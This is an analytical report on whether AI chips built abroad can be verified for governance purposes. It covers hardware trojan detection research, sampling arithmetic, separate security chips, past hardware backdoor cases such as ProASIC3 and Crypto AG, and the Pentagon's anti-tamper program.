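Verifiers can revoke stolen keys, so a theft need not do permanent damage, as Baker and colleagues note. But suppose a regulator learns that someone left the plant a year ago with the keys to 50,000 chips. Revoking them all would stop the copies but also invalidate the 50,000 real chips, most of whose owners have probably done nothing wrong. Revocation is also useless against a theft that nobody has discovered. Baker and colleagues raise a related concern about the designer's authority to sign firmware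 updates.

One precaution would be to give each chip two keys, one from the factory and one that the chip generates after delivery with the verifier's staff present. Every report would need both signatures, so someone who stole the factory key could not forge a report with it alone. But the second key is secure only if the circuit that generates it is sound, so someone still has to inspect that circuit.

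### Finding a changed circuit

The Pentagon has paid for research on this kind of inspection since the 2000s. DARPA started its TRUST program in response to the Defense Science Board's warning about foreign foundries. The program covered malicious changes made during design, changes made in an untrusted foundry, and changes to programmable chips. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led a red team, the University of Southern California produced test chips, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory set the measurements. Raytheon was the lead integrator among the contractors trying to find the changes.

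The program assumed that an adversary could already alter the chip and tested only whether anyone could detect the change. It counted any change, malicious or not, according to DARPA's summary, *TRUST*. Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale of the Johns Hopkins laboratory explained the scoring in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (2008). To pass the first of three yearly phases, a team checking an untrusted foundry's work had to find 90 percent of the altered transistors in a chip of 100,000, wrongly flag no more than one in 1,000, and finish within 480 hours of human and machine time. The target for detecting changes made during design was 80 percent. The later phases called for larger chips, less time and fewer errors.

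These were pass marks, not results, and they were very modest compared with what an AI chip would require. Nvidia's H100 has 800,000 times as many transistors as the first-phase chip. A laboratory that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the H100's transistors would have 80 million false alarms to investigate.

Wilt and colleagues also argue that a foundry's good record cannot establish trust in its next product, because an adversary may leave many designs alone when the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit, then alter one that matters. This argument applies directly to TSMC and is logically right, but it may be too strict as practical advice. TSMC would lose an enormous amount of business if customers caught it altering chips, which is a reason to expect honesty from the company, though a much weaker reason to expect it from every employee.

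A second program, IRIS, dealt with chips whose buyers lack the full design. According to DARPA's *IRIS*, it sought ways to work out a chip's function without destroying it and to judge reliability from a few samples. The program produced a microscope that scans circuits with a very narrow infrared laser beam. DARPA (2014) announced that SRI International, a research institute, had delivered it to the Navy's laboratory in Crane, Indiana, where engineers were to use it on suspect parts, including chips that police had confiscated. The microscope is valuable against counterfeits, but finding a few extra gates in a new part is much harder than finding a recycled or relabeled one.

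The clearest public evidence comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, an experiment in Germany and Belgium by Puschner, Moos and colleagues on four chips from progressively finer manufacturing processes. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so the red team altered the design files at ten random places per chip, which produces the same kind of mismatch between chip and files as altering the chip would. Across the four chips, the changes affected 40 of about 3.4 million logic cells, the small standard blocks from which designers build a circuit. The blue team, which did not know where the changes were, ground and etched each chip from the back, photographed its lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the pictures with the files.

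| Process | Logic cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. Dirt was part of the problem, because a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on that chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers expected a clean room, a better microscope and machine learning to improve the results.

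The results are encouraging for small chips, but an H100 would be much harder to inspect. Imaging slightly less than one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip took 36 hours. The H100 covers about 800 square millimeters, so at that rate one microscope would need nearly three and a half years to image a single layer. The H100's much finer features would also require sharper images. At the same false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms. The red team also placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose where to make them. Dorschel and colleagues, who reanalyzed the same data, conclude that better microscopes alone may not make every malicious change visible and that designers of security-critical chips should plan for inspection from the start.

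Designing a layout that leaves an attacker no room is also difficult. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totaling 23 designers tried to secure layouts for a 7-nanometer process against three attackers. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses.

### How many chips to open

Because detailed imaging destroys the chip, an inspector has to work from a sample. Let *p* be the share of altered chips in a shipment and *d* the chance that the laboratory spots an altered chip when it examines one. Each chip drawn at random then exposes the problem with probability *pd* and fails to with probability 1 − *pd*. If the shipment is much larger than the sample, the chance that *n* chips all fail to expose it is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of detection, that figure has to fall to 0.05, which gives

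*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *pd*).

If 1 percent of the chips are altered and the laboratory catches every altered chip it examines, *n* is 298.1, so the inspector must open 299 chips. If the laboratory catches only 90 percent of them, the number rises to 332. An imperfect laboratory is therefore tolerable if its misses are random. But if only ten chips in a shipment of 100,000 are altered, even a perfect laboratory would have to destroy about 26,000 chips, after correcting for the large sample.

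Finding no altered chips in a sample of 299 is good evidence that less than 1 percent of the chips are altered, but a batch of 100,000 could still contain nearly 1,000 altered chips.

A change in the masks, by contrast, affects every chip, so *p* is 100 percent and a perfect laboratory needs to examine only one. With *d* at 0.9 the formula gives two, but it assumes that the second examination is independent of the first. If the laboratory missed the change because its method cannot detect it, examining more chips the same way will not help. The inspector would do better to spend the money on a different method or laboratory.

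An inspector can find a change in a few chips by comparing them with the others, without knowing much about the design. If all the chips share the change, comparing them won't reveal it, so the inspector needs a design file from a trustworthy source, which a Chinese inspector who suspects the American designer does not have.

### Proposed remedies

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues at Oxford reviewed the available defenses in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They propose several layers of defense, with the strictest assurance for the chips and production steps where an attack would do the most harm. This is sensible because nobody can inspect everything. For an AI chip, it would mean concentrating on key loading, the small block that holds the key, and the permanent startup code, which the owner often cannot update after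 manufacture. But an attacker may target whatever received less attention. For example, someone could alter the wires that let the block stop the processor, which would leave the block of little use even if it checked licenses perfectly.

Baker and colleagues suggest removing the layers of randomly chosen chips one at a time, scanning each layer and checking it against the claimed design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so they propose dividing the work among many copies of the chip, each taken down to a different layer and all scanned at once. A laboratory could also scan only the security block. At the German team's pace, one microscope would take about 15 months to scan 299 samples of a one-square-millimeter block, compared with roughly a thousand years for 299 whole H100s.

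The inspector has to know which kind of attack the test is for before deciding to split the layers among copies. Splitting works well for a mask-level change, which is in every copy, but badly for a change in only a few chips, because the laboratory sees just one layer of each chip it destroys. If 1 percent of chips are altered and the change shows in one layer out of 100, *d* falls to 0.01 and the required sample rises from 299 chips to about 30,000.

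To check a scan, an inspector also needs the chip's design, which chip companies guard closely. Baker and colleagues reply that disclosure may do less harm than it appears to, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. This is unlikely to reassure companies much. It is easier to ask them to publish only the design of the security block, but the inspector must then confirm that the block controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

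The Oxford proposal would limit disclosure by having a neutral authority check production and share data in ways that protect trade secrets. This would be difficult politically as well as technically, because the US and Chinese governments would both have to accept the authority's staff, and many of the people qualified to do the work have spent their careers at the companies they would be checking. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, sketches a quality-assurance procedure that would keep buyers from having to rely on the manufacturer's honesty alone. Rival governments could do something similar by sending chips from the same random sample to separate laboratories. If the results disagreed, both sides could examine the same images.

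A more promising approach is to put the governance function in a separate security chip instead of the AI processor. Such a chip can be much slower than the processor, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so it does not need TSMC's latest process. An American regulator could order it from one of the Pentagon's accredited foundries. The chip could also be made with 40-nanometer or older technology, in which Puschner and colleagues found every change. The same paper estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years.

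*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the two sides of a treaty could build confidence in a shared design. They would exchange design documents and source code, and experts from each side would question every decision. Anything the designers could not justify would lead to an investigation. This is realistic for a small security chip, but hardly for a whole AI processor.

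A separate security chip can check only the data it receives. If it depends on the AI processor's own reports, a backdoor in the processor can falsify them. The holder may also try to disconnect the security chip or route data around it, so it needs physical protection.

Research on hardware for AI governance has so far received little funding. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the family of designs that includes the separate security chip, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general. By comparison, DARPA awarded $6.6 million in 2011 for IRIS test chips alone, according to Defense Industry Daily.

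### What a foreign-made chip can prove, and to whom

An American regulator is in the best position to verify foreign-made chips because it can require the designer to open its files, sample chips at random as they arrive from Taiwan, and insist that keys be loaded under supervision in the United States after packaging. Under these conditions, a Taiwanese-made chip can credibly prove its identity and firmware to the regulator when it ships to its buyer. The remaining risk from the factory is a subtle change that laboratory tests cannot detect, but this seems small compared with what a hostile holder could do later.

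A Chinese buyer can verify less. By opening samples, it can check that the chips match one another and, if the designer publishes the security block's design, that the block matches it. No laboratory has publicly shown that it can examine a whole leading AI processor, so the buyer cannot rule out a hidden function elsewhere in the chip. It also cannot confirm by inspection that the designer kept no copies of the factory keys. The buyer could have the chips generate new keys under its own supervision, but the US government could not rely on those keys as proof.

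A treaty body needs evidence both governments will accept. The best candidate for providing it is the separate security chip, with a published design and an older manufacturing process, if both sides take samples apart and watch the keys being generated. Its records of what it measures directly, such as the data passing between processors, could be credible. It could not show that the processors themselves are trustworthy, so for now a treaty should not depend on data the processors generate about their own activity.

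## Alleged and confirmed backdoors in military and commercial hardware

Nobody can yet search a whole AI processor for hidden functions, so buyers and governments judge the danger partly from past cases. Four cases come up often: a Syrian radar that failed in 2007, a programmable chip that researchers probed electronically in 2012, server boards that Bloomberg wrote about in 2018 and 2021, and the cipher machines of the Swiss company Crypto AG. People call all four backdoors, but the evidence ranges from almost nothing to the CIA's own internal history.

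### The Syrian radar

In September 2007, Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear installation in northeastern Syria, and a supposedly state-of-the-art Syrian radar gave no warning. Bloggers soon suggested that the radar's commercial microprocessors contained a hidden backdoor, and that the attackers had sent a code to shut the chips down. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) brought the idea to a wider audience of engineers but presented it as speculation.

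Adee also reported an anonymous American defense contractor's claim that a European chip maker had recently built a remote kill switch into its microprocessors. According to the contractor, French defense companies had used the chips so that France could disable equipment that fell into hostile hands. IEEE Spectrum, which published the article, could not independently confirm the claim. Even if true, it would not be evidence about what happened in Syria.

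The only physical evidence for the Syrian story is that the radar failed. Jamming would explain the failure just as well, and early accounts of the raid attributed it to jamming. A kill switch would have required much more, since someone had to alter the chips before the radar's maker installed them, expect them to end up in Syrian air defenses, and have a way to send them a signal years later. This is possible, because radars are built to receive radio signals, but nobody has publicly produced an altered chip from the radar. There is no official reply either, because Israel did not acknowledge the raid until March 2018. Bentham's Gaze's *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips* (2018), a post on a security research blog, still called the story a rumor, and its status has not changed since.

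### The ProASIC3 and its test functions

The evidence in the ProASIC3 case is much better, because the researchers had the chip itself to examine. The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array, a chip sold as a blank grid of circuits that each customer configures for a particular job. A configuration can represent years of design work, so customers want to stop competitors from copying it. Actel, the American company that launched the chip in 2005, told customers that nobody could read a configuration back out by any method, because the chip had no function for doing so.

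In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported finding undocumented functions behind a secret key. They studied the port that manufacturers use to test and program chips, and measured tiny changes in the chip's power use as it handled different commands. The designers had protected the key about as strongly as the customer's own passcode. Skorobogatov and Woods extracted the key in about a day, and estimated that standard laboratory equipment would have needed 2,000 years.

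With the key and some further analysis, they could read out the customer's configuration and change protected settings. Several related Actel products had the same functions. According to the Skorobogatov and Woods conference slides, devices of the same type usually shared keys, so extracting one key could expose many chips.

Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that this was an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* quotes the company as saying that it had disabled the facility in all shipped devices, and that nobody could enter it on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. In Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor in its chips, researchers disagree*, the researchers responded that the company had not told customers they needed to set a special fuse to get the full protection,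 and that the same measuring technique could recover the passcode within hours. Microsemi said it could not confirm the attack because it did not have the researchers' equipment.

Much of the dispute was about the word "backdoor". Skorobogatov and Woods use it for an undocumented function that opens a customer's protected design when that is supposed to be impossible, and what they found fits that definition. They also argued that the function was deliberate, because they found traces of it in Actel's own design software. That argument is convincing, but engineers also build test modes deliberately, so the traces are better evidence of who built the function than of why. Sahu (2024), in *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors*, calls it unclear whether the manufacturer or someone else in the supply chain inserted the function. This seems too cautious. The function almost certainly came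 from Actel, since a foundry worker who secretly altered the masks could hardly have added matching entries to Actel's software.

Many readers in 2012 nevertheless took it for Chinese sabotage. An early draft had leaked, and a typical headline was Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012). Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denies ever blaming China. But the same page reproduces a letter to government officials that opens with British fears of Chinese spy equipment and then describes the chip as made in China, so the misunderstanding is unsurprising.

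In Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), security researcher Robert Graham dismissed the Chinese and military angles as scaremongering, but also called Microsemi's reply dishonest because the researchers had read out data that the company said was unreadable. Graham also pointed out that leftover debugging functions are very common. Security Affairs' *China-made US military chip, security backdoor or debugging functionality?* reports Graham's estimate that about 20 percent of home routers and half of industrial control computers have a backdoor of some kind. Licensed blocks often include debugging circuits, which cost money to remove.

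According to Skorobogatov, Microsemi later confirmed that the function was the factory test interface, so the access was real but its purpose was probably innocent. No public evidence shows that anyone used it against a customer. Because the function is in the silicon, no update can remove it from chips already sold.

A Chinese laboratory that found a similar function in an American AI chip would have the same difficulty. A repair engineer and a spy could use the same circuit, and examining it under a microscope cannot show what either intends or whether they have permission.

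### The Supermicro reports

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny extra chips on server motherboards from Supermicro, an American company, while subcontractors were making the boards in China. The altered boards had supposedly reached the data centers of dozens of companies, including Apple and Amazon. This would be what *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) calls an assembly attack, in which the attacker adds a component to the finished board and does not need to change the circuits inside any existing chip.

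Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all strongly denied the story. Sahu notes that later investigations by security researchers and government agencies did not substantiate it.

Bloomberg published a second, broader report in February 2021. It said that the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending data to China in 2010 because of code hidden in the chips that start the machines, that hackers had entered Intel's network in 2014 through a supplier's update site, and that the FBI had warned several companies in 2015 about an extra chip in one manufacturer's servers. Supermicro rejected this report too. Only the FBI warning concerns added hardware. The other two claims describe attacks on software, so proving them would not prove that anyone had put an extra chip on a board.

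An added component is one of the easiest hardware changes to demonstrate, because whoever finds it can photograph it, X-ray it and send the board to other laboratories. If dozens of companies had received altered boards, at least one board should have surfaced publicly in the eight years since the first report, but none has. Bloomberg said this was because American officials had kept the discoveries secret while they studied China's methods. That could account for the government's silence, but it does not explain very well why no private researcher or second-hand buyer has found a board. The 2018 story is therefore probably wrong, or at least badly exaggerated, although nobody can rule out a few altered boards. Levine fairly points out that the attack is realistic even if the events are unverifiable. That is a good reason to inspect boards, but it does not make the reports more likely to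 be true.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, which American and German intelligence secretly owned, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) bases this account on a 96-page CIA history from 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. Neither government disputed that the documents were authentic.

The American services had been using the company since the 1950s with the agreement of its Swedish owner. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought it together. From then on, the CIA and the NSA helped choose its staff, design its technology, weaken its algorithms and pick its sales targets. Customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American juntas and the Vatican. At times in the 1980s, the company's machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign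 government messages the NSA decoded. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA carried on alone until 2018.

A cipher machine typically combines each message with a long stream of characters that is supposed to be unpredictable. If the stream follows a pattern, someone who knows the pattern can recover the message with a realistic amount of work, so the backdoor in these machines did not need a kill switch or a hidden transmitter. The customer sees nothing wrong, because the text still looks scrambled and the machine at the other end still decodes it correctly.

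The Swiss authorities came close to discovering this long before the public did. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into export machines. The government's signals specialists recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor conclusively refute the accusation. They had found a mismatch between the machine's logic circuit and its user documentation, but could not say whether it was sabotage. This account comes from *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence services.

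The police investigated again in 1994, after Iran had jailed one of the company's salesmen for nine months. They questioned the salesman and 20 other current and former staff and advisers, but only two could describe any alleged manipulation. The inquiry closed without establishing who owned the company. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 but had not told the police or the responsible ministers. It was collecting technical details so that it could read the weak machines' traffic itself.

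Switzerland's own Crypto AG machines were sound, according to every check that the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation reviewed. Swiss officials had the expertise to test what they bought, and the company was close enough for them to influence its designs. The delegation's report concludes that a government has practically no such influence over a foreign supplier. Most of Crypto AG's customers were foreign governments. The Soviet Union and China were too suspicious of the company to buy from it.

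Crypto AG's machines would have passed a test for counterfeits, because the company named on the label made them. Securing the factory against outsiders would not have helped either, because the company's owners, backed by an allied government, weakened the machines. This precedent is more relevant to a foreign buyer of American AI chips than any scenario involving a corrupt foundry worker in Taiwan.

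### Whether factory attacks are rare or unseen

None of these four cases is a confirmed malicious change to a chip's circuits at a foundry. Sahu's search for real-world backdoors in chips and circuit boards found only two examples, the ProASIC3 and Supermicro, and neither is a confirmed foundry attack. Either such attacks are very rare or they happen without the public hearing of them.

There are good reasons for such backdoors to be rare. An attacker has to prepare years ahead and usually has easier ways in, such as a software flaw or a stolen password. A government with enough money can buy the supplier, as the CIA did. Exposure would also badly damage a manufacturer. An unproven accusation in Bloomberg's first report on Supermicro cut the company's share price by about 40 percent that day.

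Successful attacks may also remain unseen for several reasons. Levine says that there is no sure way to tell whether a chip has been tampered with, and few laboratories try. Sahu notes that an attacker can disguise a backdoor as an ordinary design flaw. Companies that find a backdoor also have little reason to announce it. Crypto AG's customers used weak machines for decades, and leaked documents rather than laboratory tests finally confirmed that the weakness was deliberate.

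The lack of public cases is weak evidence against well-hidden factory attacks. If there had been 100 such attacks, each with an independent 1 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that none would have become public is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance of exposure, the figure would fall to less than one in 30,000.

The record is therefore decent evidence against large, conspicuous attacks, such as an extra component on thousands of boards, but very little evidence against a subtle change in a few chips for one customer. Even a change in every chip could escape notice if it looked like a test function. *Security, Reliability and Backdoors* (Skorobogatov, 2014) lists backdoors in industrial test equipment and in a smartcard chip, which suggests that people who look for undocumented access do find it. But these findings do not show that anyone altered the products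 at a factory.

Factory attacks have probably been rare, mainly because the alternatives are much easier. They may not stay rare for AI chips, since few earlier chips were worth the effort. A function that could halt a rival's data centers, or exempt the attacker's own from a treaty, would be a far more valuable target than a radar.

### What disclosure can and cannot prove

Crypto AG's customers never agreed to what their machines did. Baker and colleagues recommend publishing the design of a governance feature, so the same objection would not apply to it.

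Disclosure shows that the declared feature exists, but not that the chip contains nothing else. Buyers also cannot rely on the designer's documents to rule out other features. Actel denied in its documents that the ProASIC3 had a function that it did have, and the Swiss specialists' machine did not match its manual. An announcement may make some buyers more suspicious, since a company willing to add one control for the US government could presumably add another. Chinese officials' questions about Nvidia's H20 and allies' worries about the F-35 fighter come from similar suspicions.

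Designers could still make the claim easier to believe by declaring their test functions along with the governance feature. Factories need some way to test every AI chip, and anyone who can re-enter that test mode might be able to switch off a license check or read out its key. The designer should therefore state what each test function can access, who holds its keys and how the factory disables it before sale. Each chip should have its own test key, so that extracting one does not unlock the others. Permanently disabling the test mode would be safer still, but it would make returned chips harder for the manufacturer to diagnose. An inspector who later found an undeclared test function could then show a clear breach without having to prove intent.

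Selling the same chip at home and abroad would also help. Crypto AG could supply weak machines to foreign governments and sound ones to the Swiss because it made different versions. A foreign buyer of AI chips could check for different versions by comparing samples from both markets. The comparison would have to include the firmware, because chips with identical circuits can behave differently if their firmware differs.

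## The Pentagon's anti-tamper program for exported weapons

A foreign buyer who fears a backdoor will want to open the equipment, but the seller may have good reasons to prevent that. The Pentagon's anti-tamper program is meant to make reverse-engineering exported weapons slow and expensive.

### From a 1999 memo to a directive

In February 1999 the Pentagon's acquisition chief told the military services to begin using anti-tamper techniques in their weapons. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), the Pentagon wanted to sell more weapons to allies and develop more of them jointly, partly because larger orders lower unit prices. But it also reported that a growing number of countries could reverse-engineer what they obtained. Weapons could also be exposed when they were lost in combat, and one program office estimated that it had lost 30 systems during military operations.

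In 2001 the Pentagon's acquisition chief made the Air Force the executive agent for anti-tamper, so it runs the program for the whole department. The policy rested on memos until September 2015, when the Department of Defense replaced them with Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)*. The directive defines anti-tamper as engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information, the elements of a weapon whose compromise would damage its military advantage. Exploitation could mean developing a countermeasure, passing the technology to someone else or altering the weapon.

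Delay is the more realistic of the two goals. GAO wrote in 2004 that anti-tamper techniques "will not prevent exploitation" and serve to delay or discourage it. Protection therefore succeeds if it lasts until the technology is replaced. If a foreign laboratory needs six years to understand a missile's guidance system and the United States replaces that system after five, the protection has worked, even though the laboratory eventually defeated it.

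### The steps from design to export

Suppose the United States wants to sell a new air-to-air missile. The program manager, the official responsible for developing it, first lists the missile's critical program information. The casing and the rocket motor might not qualify, but the software that distinguishes an aircraft from a decoy flare probably would. Training and maintenance equipment can also contain critical items, according to *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's manual for arms sales.

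The manager then judges each item by consequence and exposure. Consequence is the harm that would follow if an adversary learned the secret. Exposure is the chance that an adversary will obtain the hardware, which is higher for a missile in a foreign depot than for the same missile on an American base. Intelligence agencies help by assessing which countries could reverse-engineer the hardware.

The next step is to choose protections. GAO's two examples are encrypting the software and covering the chips with a thin opaque coating that is difficult to remove without destroying them. A program can use both, so that an attacker who gets through the coating finds only encrypted data. The Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency* (2019), a budget document, also lists sensors, secure processors and "tamper penalties" among the technologies under development. It doesn't define "tamper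 penalties", but the term presumably covers responses such as erasing a key.

People outside the program office then evaluate the result. This is a real check on the manager, but the evaluators have limited independence because they answer to the same department. The foreign buyer has no part in the evaluation.

The last step is confirmation before export. Under the DSCA manual, the US government may not offer the missile until the executive agent has approved the anti-tamper plan in writing. A program without an approved plan must submit one at least 60 days before the intended offer. Testing must be complete 60 days before the hardware leaves, and nothing may leave until the executive agent has confirmed in writing that the tests were satisfactory. The office arranging the sale can't waive this requirement on its own, which makes it the strongest part of the process.

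DSCA's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance* (2005) required a short notice to the buyer in every sale agreement that included equipment, and the notice has been part of the standard terms since January 2011. It says that the US government "may incorporate Anti-Tamper (AT) protection into weapon systems and components" containing critical program information. The DSCA text also states that the protection will not affect operations, maintenance or logistics if the buyer follows the technical documentation.

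This notice gives buyers only a little more information than Crypto AG's customers received. The notice is standard, so a country buying trucks receives the same sentence as one buying missiles, and neither learns whether its purchase contains any anti-tamper protection or what would trigger it.

### Deciding what to protect

GAO audited the program twice and both times found it struggling with the first step. For the 2004 audit, GAO contacted 17 weapons programs and studied six of them closely. At the time, the executive agent had about $8 million a year and two full-time staff for the entire department. The officials who coordinated anti-tamper work inside each service also had other duties.

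Program managers had very different ideas of what "critical" meant. One reported 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another listed a whole system as one critical technology, which the agency broke down into about 15. A third said the program needed no protection because none of its critical technologies were classified, although the policy covers unclassified ones too. This was the program that had lost an estimated 30 systems, and the Pentagon had reported that foreign countries were trying to reverse-engineer its technology.

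Some of this was confusion, but managers also had an incentive to report no critical technologies. Most programs had no separate money for anti-tamper, so a manager who identified a critical technology had to pay for its protection out of a budget meant for other things. In 2004 a manager who found none did not need the agreement of the service's anti-tamper coordinator. A committee that reviews exports of stealth technology told GAO that it had ordered two managers who reported no critical technologies to reconsider.

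The most serious failure was inconsistency between the military services. An intelligence official described a case in which two services used the same critical technology but only one had protected it. An adversary could have studied the unprotected version and applied what it learned to the protected one. Both systems were eventually protected, but the official thought the same thing could happen again.

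The military services apparently protected similar technologies inconsistently. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) describes a program that had identified critical information in its system, while the program for a similar system in another service had identified none and had no plans for protection. Contractors who worked for several services were asking why one service protected a technology that another ignored. The Navy had started a database to catch such cases. The Army contributed to it, but the Air Force did not yet, and the Missile Defense Agency's information was too highly classified for it.

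By then the executive agent had four staff. All of GAO's 2004 recommendations were still open, though the Pentagon had acted on parts of them. One Air Force office had spent two years trying different ways to draw up its list of critical information. Some programs had received contradictory intelligence about which countries could reverse-engineer their equipment. Four of the five programs that had experience choosing protections had trouble working out how much protection was enough.

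The 2015 directive addresses some of these complaints. For example, it requires the Air Force to compare anti-tamper plans across the department so that similar technologies get similar protection. It is unknown whether this works in practice, because the 2008 report appears to be the last public audit devoted to the program.

### Costs, delays and melted components

The 2004 audit is also the best public source on what anti-tamper costs an individual weapons program. GAO withheld the programs' names, but gave these figures:

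| Program | Cost of protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade with a protected receiver | $31 million, or 10 percent of total unit cost | The largest customer might buy fewer units |
| Program without enough money | $56 million, or 10 percent on top of the budget | No work until separate funding arrived |
| Program with a modified contract | $12.5 million, and perhaps $3,372 for each later unit | Contributed to a six-month delay |
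| Program protecting two technologies | $87 million, about half of it for testing | Perhaps five years' work, and only if the system was approved for export |
| International program | Not yet estimated | 60 days' delay while waiting for the estimate |

The contractor in the third case originally proposed $35 million of work, and the program office lowered the price by rejecting some techniques. GAO does not report whether the cheaper package was good enough. A program manager could see the savings immediately, but might never find out if a foreign laboratory defeated the weaker protection.

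Several of the programs with large cost increases or delays had started anti-tamper work late, when development was already under way or finished. Pentagon officials agreed that planning for anti-tamper from the beginning is cheaper. This is very plausible, since a coating or sensor affects heat, weight, testing and repair. But the Pentagon had not collected cost data systematically, so nobody could estimate how much more it costs to start late.

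Some protections damaged the equipment they were meant to protect. In one program, the team applying a coating did not coordinate with the teams working on the rest of the system, and the program learned only just before production that the coating caused malfunctions. It got a temporary waiver to test the weapon without the coating. Another program tried a general-purpose coating, which also made its system malfunction. A national laboratory tried to fix the problem and melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a different coating and other protections that worked.

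A third program needed a technique for protecting miniature components. Researchers had expected to finish it in 2002, but by the time of the audit the estimate was 2006. Meanwhile, the program relied on American military personnel to keep the equipment in a locked room whenever it was in a foreign country. Pentagon officials considered this less reliable than building protection into the hardware.

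### What the program spends now, and what it keeps secret

The executive agent's budget has grown greatly since the first audit. It spent $8.5 million in fiscal 2004, according to the Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* (2005), and $45.8 million in fiscal 2010, according to the Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* (2011). Its budget fell to $32.8 million in fiscal 2019 before rising again. The *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, lists $65.4 million for fiscal 2025, $62.8 million for fiscal 2026 and a request for $130.6 million for fiscal 2027. The Army and Navy are requesting another $10 million between them.

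The summary tables give no reason for the sudden doubling. The money goes to policy, training, research, laboratory equipment and the evaluation of protections across the department. It does not include what individual weapons programs spend on their own protection, which could easily be larger. In 2004, one program wanted $87 million, about ten times the executive agent's annual budget.

Most other details are secret. The techniques used on a particular weapon are usually classified, because knowing them would help an attacker. The Air Force also classifies any further breakdown of the executive agent's spending. GAO's 2008 auditors did not evaluate whether the programs had enough protection. No public record shows how often foreign laboratories have tried to defeat these protections, how often they succeeded, or how long it took.

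### The drone that Iran captured

The best-known possible test of anti-tamper protection involves an aircraft that was lost rather than exported. The United States and Iran do not dispute the basic facts. In early December 2011 an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone built by Lockheed Martin, came down in northeastern Iran. Iranian television showed it a few days later, apparently almost intact. President Obama said that the United States had asked for it back, and Iran refused.

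An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had captured the drone by jamming its control link and feeding it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction for the loss.

Iran's claims about what it learned from the drone are also unproven. In April 2012 an Iranian general said engineers had decoded the drone's data, and cited details of its past maintenance and flights as evidence. Iranian television later broadcast video that it said came from the aircraft. Iran displayed what it called a copy in 2014, and in February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as based on the RQ-170.

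The copies are the strongest evidence that Iran gained something, but they reveal little about anti-tamper protection, because coatings and encryption cannot hide a wing's shape from someone who can measure the aircraft. If the video was genuine, Iran obtained some images, but stored images may have had much weaker protection than the sensors or flight software. The maintenance details could have come from other intelligence.

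The public also doesn't know what protection the drone carried, so the case doesn't show whether anti-tamper works, but it does illustrate two problems. Once the aircraft was on the ground in Iran, the United States couldn't recover it or see what was happening to it, so any protection had to work without help. The American government also couldn't easily rebut Iran's claims, because a convincing rebuttal might have required it to describe the protection.

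An AI chip regulator could face the second problem too. If a government announced that its engineers had unlocked a shipment of restricted chips, the regulator would have to decide whether to believe it, and other buyers would be watching what it decided. A public demonstration on a genuine chip would show whether the method works, but not how many chips the government had used it on.

### How much time protection buys for an AI chip

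An opponent who opens a captured missile still has to understand its software, design a jammer or decoy that exploits it, test the result and get it to the troops. Iran took more than two years to turn even the visible shape of the RQ-170 into a claimed copy. These delays give the missile's owner more time. By contrast, a data center operator who disables the license check on an AI chip can start training a model the same day.

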